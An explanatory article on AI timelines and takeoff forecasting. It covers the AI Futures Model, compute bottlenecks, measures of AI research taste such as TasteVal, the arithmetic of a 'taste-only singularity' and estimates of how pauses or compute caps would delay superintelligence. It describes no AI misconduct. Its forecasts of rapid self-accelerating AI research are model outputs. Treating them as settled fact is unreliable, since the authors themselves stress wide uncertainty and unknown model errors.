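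With a β of 1, the gain would be twofold, or less than eight months of progress, and with a β of 0.3 it would be tenfold, or about 25 months. Kwa uses this whole range of β values in METR's note on the simpler timelines model. Raising β to 0.9 in that model delays the median date for 99% automation of AI research from 2032 to 2034.

The AI Futures Project found that its April 2025 model left out this fading and implicitly assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would double software growth forever. In the example with a β of 0.5, that assumption would leave software 243 times better after five years than it would otherwise have been, instead of just under four times better. Correcting this mistake was one reason the December model gave later dates.

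AI's contribution to research goes beyond a single doubling, because better software raises research effort again. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They measured capability with the benchmark index ECI, on which one extra point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. They assumed that in the long run a 15% gain in software efficiency takes 15% more research effort, because both had been growing about threefold a year. Each new ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

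The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable benefit. Even if AI now made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the survey about Claude Mythos Preview, the gain would average only 9% per point. The gain in research effort would be smaller still, because labour is only one input to research. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the newest points could add considerably more than the early ones.

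### Four kinds of speedup

A claim that AI has made research "three times faster" could refer to any of four quantities. The table lists them, with figures from one worked example.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding uplift | How much faster AI makes the coding | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | How much more valuable AI makes all of a researcher's work | 2.83 |
| Software R&D uplift | How much AI speeds up software research with the same compute | 1.77 |
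| Overall acceleration | How much AI speeds up the growth of effective compute | 1.36 |

The example starts from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa used this to estimate researcher uplift. Researchers also think, write and talk to colleagues, and Kwa assumed that coding took half their time before AI and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. He combined the two halves with a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES formula in the special case where *r* is 0:

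researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

This result depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. Across Kwa's range for coding uplift, from about 5 to 23, researcher uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. A higher coding uplift implies that the extra code is worth less, so the two effects nearly cancel. Code and other work can't be perfect complements here, because in that case people who started out spending half their time coding could at most double their output.

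The quality of the code matters more. Kwa's discount for low-stakes code lowers the estimate from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66, and also adjusting for AI's wordier code lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the original 2.83 rises to 3.22. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

To get from researcher uplift to software R&D uplift, Kwa borrowed a rough formula from Greenblatt:

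research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.52. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's effect on the pace of its progress was "well short of" a doubling, although its staff reported much larger gains. The exponent of 0.55 gives labour more weight than the 0.3 in the throughput example, but it covers all research labour, including the choice of experiments, which the AI Futures Model counts as research taste.

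Overall acceleration is smaller again because AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute in the model. Suppose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency would grow threefold without AI. An uplift of 1.77 raises yearly software growth to 3^1.77, or about sevenfold. Effective compute then grows about 25-fold a year instead of 10.8-fold, which is 1.36 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. This is only the initial effect, before ideas get harder to find.

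Kwa didn't find the figure of 1.77 reassuring, because compute is growing too. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, the formula would give a 5.1-fold increase. Kwa describes this as progress becoming 5.1 times faster, but in the AI Futures Model's equation it would be an increase in effort. By then, software would have improved at least ninefold, which with a β of 0.5 would make each further gain at least three times as hard. Software would therefore grow at most 1.7 times as fast as it would today without AI.

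### How well labour can replace compute

All these estimates depend on how much researchers can achieve with a limited number of chips. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that machine learning is an experimental science, so past a certain point extra researchers would only wait for the same experiments. Because ideas also get harder to find, they expect progress to slow unless the company gets more chips.

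Davidson restates this argument with the CES formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of *r* in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4. At that value, if labour and compute have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers couldn't make software progress more than six times faster than today. The limit rises to 32 times if *r* is −0.2 and to 1,024 times if it is −0.1.

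With the AI Futures Model's *r* of −0.155, the ceiling would be nearly 90 with equal weights but 10 with a weight of 0.7 on compute. Forecasters who agree about *r* can still disagree widely about the ceiling if they weight compute differently.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between labor and compute at AI companies directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If labor and compute are good substitutes, a company should use much more compute per employee.

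Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's *r* corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they measured research compute in the ordinary way, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest training runs, they got about −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

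Both results come from companies spending a growing share of their money on compute. Compute was getting cheaper, so they appeared to be replacing people with it. But training runs were growing so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending more on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

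The data don't show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a changing ratio would, especially in the near-frontier version. When they calculated compute prices another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 rather than above it, and very close to the AI Futures Model's value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

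They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI's recent history gives some evidence against a very hard bottleneck. Davidson notes that over the preceding decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If such experiments were the main limit, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. A reader of Davidson's note added that the ratio of labour to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this objection persuasive against a formula based on total compute, but less so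 against one based on near-frontier experiments.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* proposes a thought experiment in which an AI company has the same total compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and less time. Someone who thinks this company would make much less progress should expect a company with more and faster researchers to make much more, unless today's level of labour is special in some way.

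The throughput formula roughly satisfies this test. With *a* at 0.7, cutting serial coding labour to a tenth divides throughput by 2.2, and increasing it tenfold multiplies throughput by 1.8. If *r* were −2, the same changes would divide throughput by 5.5 but multiply it by only 1.2. A strong bottleneck therefore requires the coincidence that today's companies have about as much labour as they can use.

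The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expect compute to limit progress, but they still expect AI labour to speed it up. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very uncertain. Their guesses covered all cognitive labour, including choosing better experiments, so the range isn't directly comparable with the model's ceiling of 2 to 201 for coding alone.

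### The formula at extreme ratios

The choice between CES and Cobb-Douglas hardly matters near the present, but it matters more as *L* grows. In the throughput example, raising *L* to 4 gives a throughput of 1.47 with the model's CES formula and 1.52 with Cobb-Douglas. Raising it to 100 gives 2.9 and 4.0, and raising it to a million gives 7.3 and 63. Only the Cobb-Douglas figure keeps rising without limit as *L* increases.

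Lifland preferred CES because Cobb-Douglas would allow infinite progress from infinite compute and a fixed amount of labour. Kwa, who used Cobb-Douglas in METR's simpler model, didn't find this so implausible. He thought that with infinite compute, developers might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and then make discoveries in months that would otherwise take people billions of years. He also estimated that the ratio of labour to compute would change only 10- to 100-fold over the period his model covers, too little for the choice between CES and Cobb-Douglas to affect its results much. This last argument doesn't apply to the later stages of the AI Futures Model, when AI labour may grow far more than this.

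Forethought gives several reasons to distrust CES there. Economists usually estimate *r* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so Davidson calls extending the formula over many orders of magnitude "truly heroic". The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as increase in number.

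Longer-run studies tend to find values of *r* closer to zero, possibly because companies need time to reorganise production around a newly abundant input. A factory may take years, but fast AI researchers might need only weeks. In principle, enough of them could replace the chips completely, though extremely inefficiently, by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. A hard ceiling therefore can't be exactly right in the limit.

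Kwa has a similar doubt about the December model. Its estimates come from imagining human researchers with ten times the compute or unlimited coding help, so they don't account for the possibility that a superhuman researcher could learn to run the same experiment with far fewer chips.

For these reasons Davidson thinks *r* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, a range that includes the AI Futures Model's value. The exact value within this range makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so limited compute might stop an explosion in its later stages without preventing it from starting. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software progress could multiply effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year with no new hardware.

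### Research that needs less compute

Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research projects that need more thinking and fewer chips. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this shift, which is one reason Lifland's own takeoff forecast is faster than the model's.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought suggested making the change by running smaller experiments, generating better synthetic data, and working on scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and complete tasks. AI could also stop unpromising experiments early. Davidson argues that compute is a bottleneck only if it blocks all such routes.

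More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the systems it tests don't become more capable. Near-frontier experiments don't benefit, because an improvement that halves the compute an experiment needs also allows a more capable system to be trained with the same compute, and testing methods for that system takes as much compute as before. The benefit therefore depends on whether the company can use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale.

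Past discoveries suggest that research using little compute yields limited gains. Epoch AI distinguishes between improvements that work at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. It combined three well-known improvements that work at any scale, LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, in a small language model. Together they had about the same effect as using 3.5 times as much compute. Improvements that depend on large amounts of compute have had the same effect as using 10 to 50 times as much or more.

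A low-compute research programme could miss those larger gains, or find them but not be able to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software efficiency in pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better methods would stop helping until the company had enough training compute to use them. The AI Futures Model can't represent this, because effective compute counts an improvement equally at every scale.

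But the evidence comes from years when compute was growing rapidly, so companies had much more reason to look for methods that worked best at large scale than for methods that would get more out of a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise this as another possible explanation for the pattern. If they are right, the record understates what a company could find by putting a huge AI workforce on the problem.

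## Research taste and the speed of takeoff

Once chips are scarce, extra coding labour barely raises experiment throughput, so most of the acceleration after AI automates coding comes from research taste. The length of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves.

### Putting a number on taste

The model gives the company's median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. With the same number of experiments, the top researcher would get 3.7 times as much out of them. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The top researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which makes the factor

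3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

AI's taste, measured on the same scale, rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so taste itself grows as a power of effective compute. Forecasters enter this rate, called the taste slope, as the number of standard deviations AI gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lifland's median was 2.1. At that rate, AI would go from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's in about a year and a half, or sooner if research had sped up by then.

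AI replaces each researcher whose taste it exceeds. The company's overall taste is the average across all research positions, using the AI's taste for the positions it fills. The table shows the result for the lognormal distribution above.

| AI's level | AI's taste | Researchers replaced | Company's average taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | None | 1.09 |
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 16% | 1.11 |
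| Median | 1 | 50% | 1.23 |
| 1 above | 1.53 | 84% | 1.59 |
| 2 above | 2.33 | 97.7% | 2.34 |
| 3.1 above (top researcher) | 3.7 | 99.9% | 3.70 |

An AI as good as the median researcher raises the average by only 12%, even though it replaces half the staff. Improving the AI from there to the level of the top researcher triples the average.

Averaging probably gives too little weight to the best researchers. It counts each of them as one person among many, although a few outstanding researchers can set the direction for everyone else. The team meant to try another way of combining researchers but ran out of time. The model also leaves out any gains from people and AI combining different strengths.

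Kokotajlo described a rough check of how the model relates research taste to coding in a note to the AI Futures Project's December post. With his settings, the model predicts that in May 2030 AI will make coding ten times faster in serial terms and will have research taste equal to the median researcher's. That sounded about right to him. METR's simpler model doesn't treat taste and coding as separate skills, so it doesn't have to specify how they relate.

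### Beyond the best researcher

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the top researcher. Its taste would therefore be about 50 (3.7³) times the median researcher's. The model caps taste, so the actual figure is lower.

A little evidence suggests that, within the human range, each standard deviation of research taste multiplies a researcher's value by the same factor. The AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people about the value of researchers at different levels. It compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with that from the median to the top, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal gains. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. But these impressions can't show whether the pattern continues far beyond the best human researchers.

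If each standard deviation above the top researcher added only half as much to the logarithm of taste, a SIAR's taste would be about 14 instead of 50. It is also unclear whether "50 times better" experiments exist.

Another objection is that taste comes from experience. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and those lessons go out of date as the field moves on. Faster research would then make AI's taste go out of date sooner, so AI would need a steady supply of new experiments just to maintain it. In the model, however, AI's taste depends only on effective compute.

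### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a situation in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of software R&D uplift faster than the last. The definition assumes that AI has fully automated research, and that the company gets no more chips and no further benefit from better coding.

Whether it happens depends on two numbers. Effective compute now grows only through software efficiency, *S*, and taste grows in proportion to S^m. The number of experiments is fixed, so research effort and uplift also grow as S^m. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find at the rate β, as in the earlier law for software progress. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

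growth rate of S ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m − β)

Growth speeds up if *m* is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

For taste to double, *S* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). By the end of that doubling, the growth rate has changed by a factor of

(2^(1/m))^(m − β) = 2^(1 − β/m)

Every doubling of taste requires the same proportional increase in *S*, so its length changes by the inverse of this factor. Each doubling therefore takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

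b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The December model's median values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*. With these values, software efficiency has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double. By then, each further gain in efficiency is 2.4 times as hard, so doubling research effort isn't enough to maintain the pace. The formula gives a *b* of about 1.2, which means each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last.

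The table shows how much *b* matters if the first doubling takes six months. Four doublings cover slightly more than the distance from the top researcher to a SIAR, before accounting for the limits on taste.

| *b* | Four doublings | Eight doublings | Unlimited doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 8.2 years | Never |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 15 months | 19 months | 20 months |
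| 0.5 | 11 months | 12 months | 12 months |

With Lifland's parameters, *b* was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7, roughly the median of the April 2025 model, in 17%. Among the simulations that reached the old superhuman coder milestone in 2027, 35% had a *b* below 0.7. Low values were more common when coding automation came early because some parameter values speed up research both before and after coding is automated, and because the authors assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste.

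The formula can't give a *b* below 0.5, since neither β nor *m* is negative. The AI Futures Project calls this a limitation, but the formula still allows fast takeoffs, as the last row of the table shows.

### Fast takeoff without a singularity

A fast takeoff can happen without a taste-only singularity. The median *b* of 1.2 applies to a fixed stock of chips, but in the simulations the company keeps getting more chips. Extra training compute raises effective compute directly, which improves taste even if software doesn't improve.

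Let training compute grow at a rate *g* and software efficiency at a rate *s*. Software growth is steady when taste improves just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

m(g + s) = βs

s = mg / (β − m)

With the median values, *s* is 3.7 times *g*. If training compute doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually grow 13-fold a year, compared with about threefold recently. Growth would be faster still if the calculation included the extra experiments that new chips make possible. But software growth would take years to settle at this rate, and AI's taste might reach the model's limits first.

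The result is so large because *m* is close to β. A small change in either number can therefore make a big difference to takeoff even when it doesn't produce a singularity.

Coding also keeps improving after the automated coder (AC) arrives, though the benefits diminish. A brief investigation by the AI Futures Project suggested that compute growth was the main reason takeoffs in the December model were faster than *b* alone would imply.

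Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. He thinks whether it would accelerate with fixed compute "could go either way". AI had already sped up research about twofold without hitting a compute bottleneck, which he took as evidence against the strictest bottleneck theories, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

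### Estimating the slope

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had no direct measurements of AI's research taste, so it estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other metrics. This probably biases the estimate towards fast progress, because comparing people and AI requires tasks that are easy to score, and AI companies can more easily train their systems on such tasks.

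In 2026, P-Zero Research provided better evidence with early results from an evaluation of research taste it was developing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision of the model, incorporated these results. Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his figure for the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, giving his own parameters for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his at 3 and 4.

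The changes to the top researcher's taste look small, but their effect compounds beyond the human range. Without the model's limits, a SIAR's taste would be 64 if the top researcher's taste were 4, and 82 if it were 4.35.

Halstead reported that, in the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on P-Zero's tasks, which all have easily checked results. He also took this as a sign that the AC might come sooner, reasoning that if AI's taste was closer to human level than the authors had thought, its coding ability probably was too.

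### AI against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which P-Zero published in October, tested 20 models on eight research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist attacks. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

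The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, Claude Opus 5 had 1.29, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

A rough conversion puts Opus 5.5 close to the top of the human range. There were three experts per task on average, and the best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. If the top researcher's taste is 4 times the median researcher's, a multiplier of 2.3 adds 1.9 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 is then about 2.7 standard deviations above the median expert, compared with 3.1 for the top researcher in the AI Futures Model. But the interval for the multiplier allows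 anything from 1.2 to 4.1, and the conversion assumes that the experts are similar to an AI company's staff.

To compare their trend with the model, Jaffe and Sherburn measured it against the benchmark index ECI. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 and has doubled every 4.6 points since. Kokotajlo's parameters imply that taste doubles about every eight points. In August, Lifland and colleagues put ECI growth at 15 points a year, so the trend before GPT-5.2 corresponds to a slope of about 1.5 and the trend since to about 5.

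The next table shows the value of *b* that each slope would imply. It keeps β at 0.315 and scales the December value of *m* in proportion to the slope, assuming that the December value was based on a slope of 2.1.

| Source of the estimate | Slope | Top researcher's taste | *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.9 |
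| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| TasteVal trend before GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| TasteVal trend since GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 | 0.7 |

These values are approximate because the forecasters also differ on other parameters. In the full model, Kokotajlo's August settings produced a taste-only singularity in 51% of simulations, so his median *b* must be very close to 1.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into Kokotajlo's version, the share rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast. The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling. That range includes Kokotajlo's value of eight but not Lifland's August value of about ten.

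They also added research taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of whether AI progress could sustain itself. With taste included, progress could sustain itself in a fully automated company for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues gave for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

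### What the tasks leave out

Models have recently sped up in how quickly they reach a given score, but not in how much their final scores improve. On a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14. Final scores had doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace. The compute multiplier is closer to the AI Futures Model's definition of taste, but a company also needs its research to reach results that nobody has reached before.

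Real research rarely has a clear score to work towards. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts weren't tested on the harder version. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so the results gave no sign of slower progress on the harder version.

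Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real results from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Predicting an experiment's result is another useful part of taste, since a researcher who can do it saves the compute needed to run the experiment. The models tested had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise in the results makes unavoidable. At the present rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months.

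None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. But the experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to invent one.

Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the progress on their tasks to better tuning and to moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. They warn that progress may slow if continuing the trend requires new ideas.

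TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses what to work on. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers, then had another AI try all 415 of them. AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but not measurably more often than the experiment each model had written first. The models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing between them.

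*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) similarly found that models' ideas were reasonable but covered a narrower range than people's. A poor choice of direction matters because research proposals differ greatly in importance and tractability, as Anthropic notes in presenting a benchmark for judging AI safety proposals.

If choosing problems improves more slowly than designing experiments, modeling research taste as a single number could make takeoff look too fast. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the November 2026 model with two kinds of taste: judging whether a small-scale result will hold at large scale, and judging whether the measured result reflects what the company wants. When both improved by three standard deviations per year of progress, TED-AI, the model's version of AGI, arrived in June 2027. Cutting the second rate to 0.5 delayed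 it by 20 months, to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the delay is large for a takeoff this fast.

### Waiting for the next training run

Since August 2026 the model has simulated the leading system's training run, so software improvements take time to affect AI's taste and coding.

This delay matters most when progress is fast. Suppose the AI doing the research always uses methods that are three months old. If software efficiency triples every year, the newest methods are 1.3 times as efficient as those, and with an *m* of 0.248 the AI's taste is about 7% lower than it could be. If software efficiency grows 10,000-fold a year, the newest methods are ten times as efficient and the AI's taste is more than 40% lower. A fixed delay also prevents growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, because an earlier system with finite taste is always doing the research.

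Lifland and colleagues found that the change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model still left out other unavoidable delays. When he adjusted its results, he gave a 25% chance that these delays would make the time from AC to TED-AI at least six months.

Another purpose of the training simulation was to study policies for slowing AI development. A test case came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

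The estimate very probably comes from a later version of the AI Futures Model. Lifland attributes it to "our modeling", and for a related policy he links to an example on the model's website. The small effect fits the model's structure, because the delay happens only once and research continues during the six weeks, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

A related policy is a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic had agreed to try, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the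 wait applies to every new model, but each is limited because the company can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting research compute would have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping the share of compute used for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Unlike a waiting period, a cap directly reduces the number of experiments, and better taste can only partly make up for that.

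## What the simulations produced and what they are most sensitive to

The December model's median date for the automated coder (AC) was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and late 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Each then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved the AC date later and forecast a faster takeoff, while Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the spread around it.

### From parameter ranges to dates

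The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the median date across all the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation can differ significantly from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median.

For example, suppose a milestone takes two steps, each equally likely to last one, two or ten years. The median for each step is two years, so a run that uses the median for both takes four years. But the nine possible combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years. Their median is 11 years because five of the nine include at least one ten-year step.

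Correlations between parameters also change the result. If the second step in the example always lasts as long as the first, the total is 2, 4 or 20 years, with a one-third chance of each. The median falls to four years, but the shortest and longest totals each become three times as likely. The AI Futures Model includes such a correlation between the speeds of progress in coding and in research taste.

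Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same equations and, in December, the same present doubling time for the time horizon. They disagreed about how long a horizon an AC needs, with Lifland's median at 125 years and Kokotajlo's at three years. In the earlier illustration, that disagreement alone made a difference of between six months and two and a half years, so it could easily account for the one-year difference between their AC dates. Kokotajlo also expected AI's research taste to improve by three standard deviations per year of progress, compared with Lifland's 2.1, which makes his takeoffs faster.

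The project's website originally displayed a run with Lifland's median parameters by default. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported the dates from that run as Kokotajlo's view, and the AI Futures Project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

### The December 2025 forecasts

Most of the figures in the table come from the AI Futures Project's December post. The dates for TED-AI, the model's version of AGI, come from the project's January clarification, and the median takeoff times come from a summary Kwa posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

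| Forecaster | Quantity | Model output | All-things-considered forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | Median AC date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland | 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland | Median TED-AI date | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Lifland | Chance of AC to ASI within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland | Chance of AC to ASI within three years | 43% | 60% |
| Lifland | Median time from AC to ASI | 5 years | 2 years |
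| Kokotajlo | Median AC date | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |

Kokotajlo's adjusted medians were December 2030 for TED-AI and a year and a half for the time from AC to ASI.

Lifland's adjusted distribution for AC is lopsided. Its 10th percentile is mid-2027, five years before the median, while its 90th percentile is more than 50 years after the median. One reason is that the projected growth of compute and staff slows over time. If the company hasn't built an AC by the mid-2030s, each further gain in effective compute takes longer, so the remaining runs reach AC at dates spread over decades. A reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates could widen the uncertainty by shifting more of the probability into the years of slower growth.

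The table also shows that subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median time between the milestones. In Lifland's model output, the median TED-AI date is about five and a half years after the median AC date, but the median time from AC to ASI is only five years, even though ASI is a harder milestone than TED-AI. As in the invented example, a long delay at either stage is enough to make the final date late.

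### Why the forecasters departed from the model

Lifland's main reason for a later AC date than the model's was that the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found. He had adjusted for this in April 2025 too, when the earlier model's output for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own forecast was 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He adjusted again but gave this reason less weight, because the new model was better tested.

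His other main reason was the difficulty of creating very long tasks for AI to train on, which he said in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* this adjustment partly accounts for. If such tasks are slow to make, the time-horizon trend could flatten even while compute and algorithms keep improving.

Lifland thought that unknown mistakes would again make the model's takeoff too fast on average, but that the omissions described earlier mattered more and made it too slow. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and a shift to research that needs fewer chips. Because the hardware and economic effects would be slow to arrive, he raised the chance of reaching ASI within three years by 17 percentage points but the chance of reaching it within one year by only four. His two sets of adjustments move AC about a year and a half later but TED-AI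 about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that AC was no more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He trusted such intuitions because they had served him well before, notably in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote almost entirely by intuition. But he thought the model was more likely to be right where it and his intuition disagreed. His median from the model was already within five years, so they disagreed mostly about the later half of the distribution.

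He took seriously two possible limits of current AI, in continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training) and in data efficiency, since AI needs far more examples than people do. He doubted that AI would have to overcome either one before it could speed up research dramatically, since a company could collect experience from all its deployed agents at once and retrain its systems often. If research then sped up, he expected breakthroughs on both limits to follow soon.

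Kokotajlo also had some private information that suggested earlier dates, but he weighed it against a general caution that favored later ones. He left his median unchanged and gave more probability to both extremes, with about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

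### The parameters that matter most

The AI Futures Project's website has sliders for the five parameters that affect the results most. The doubling difficulty growth factor matters most for the AC date and can move it by two decades on its own. The present doubling time comes next, followed by the horizon an AC needs. The order of these two is based on the website test described earlier.

For the time from AC to ASI, the taste slope matters most. Kwa's summary lists six other parameters that could each stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years:

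- how far an AI's taste must exceed the best human researcher's before the model counts it as a TED-AI
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better the top researcher's taste is than the median researcher's
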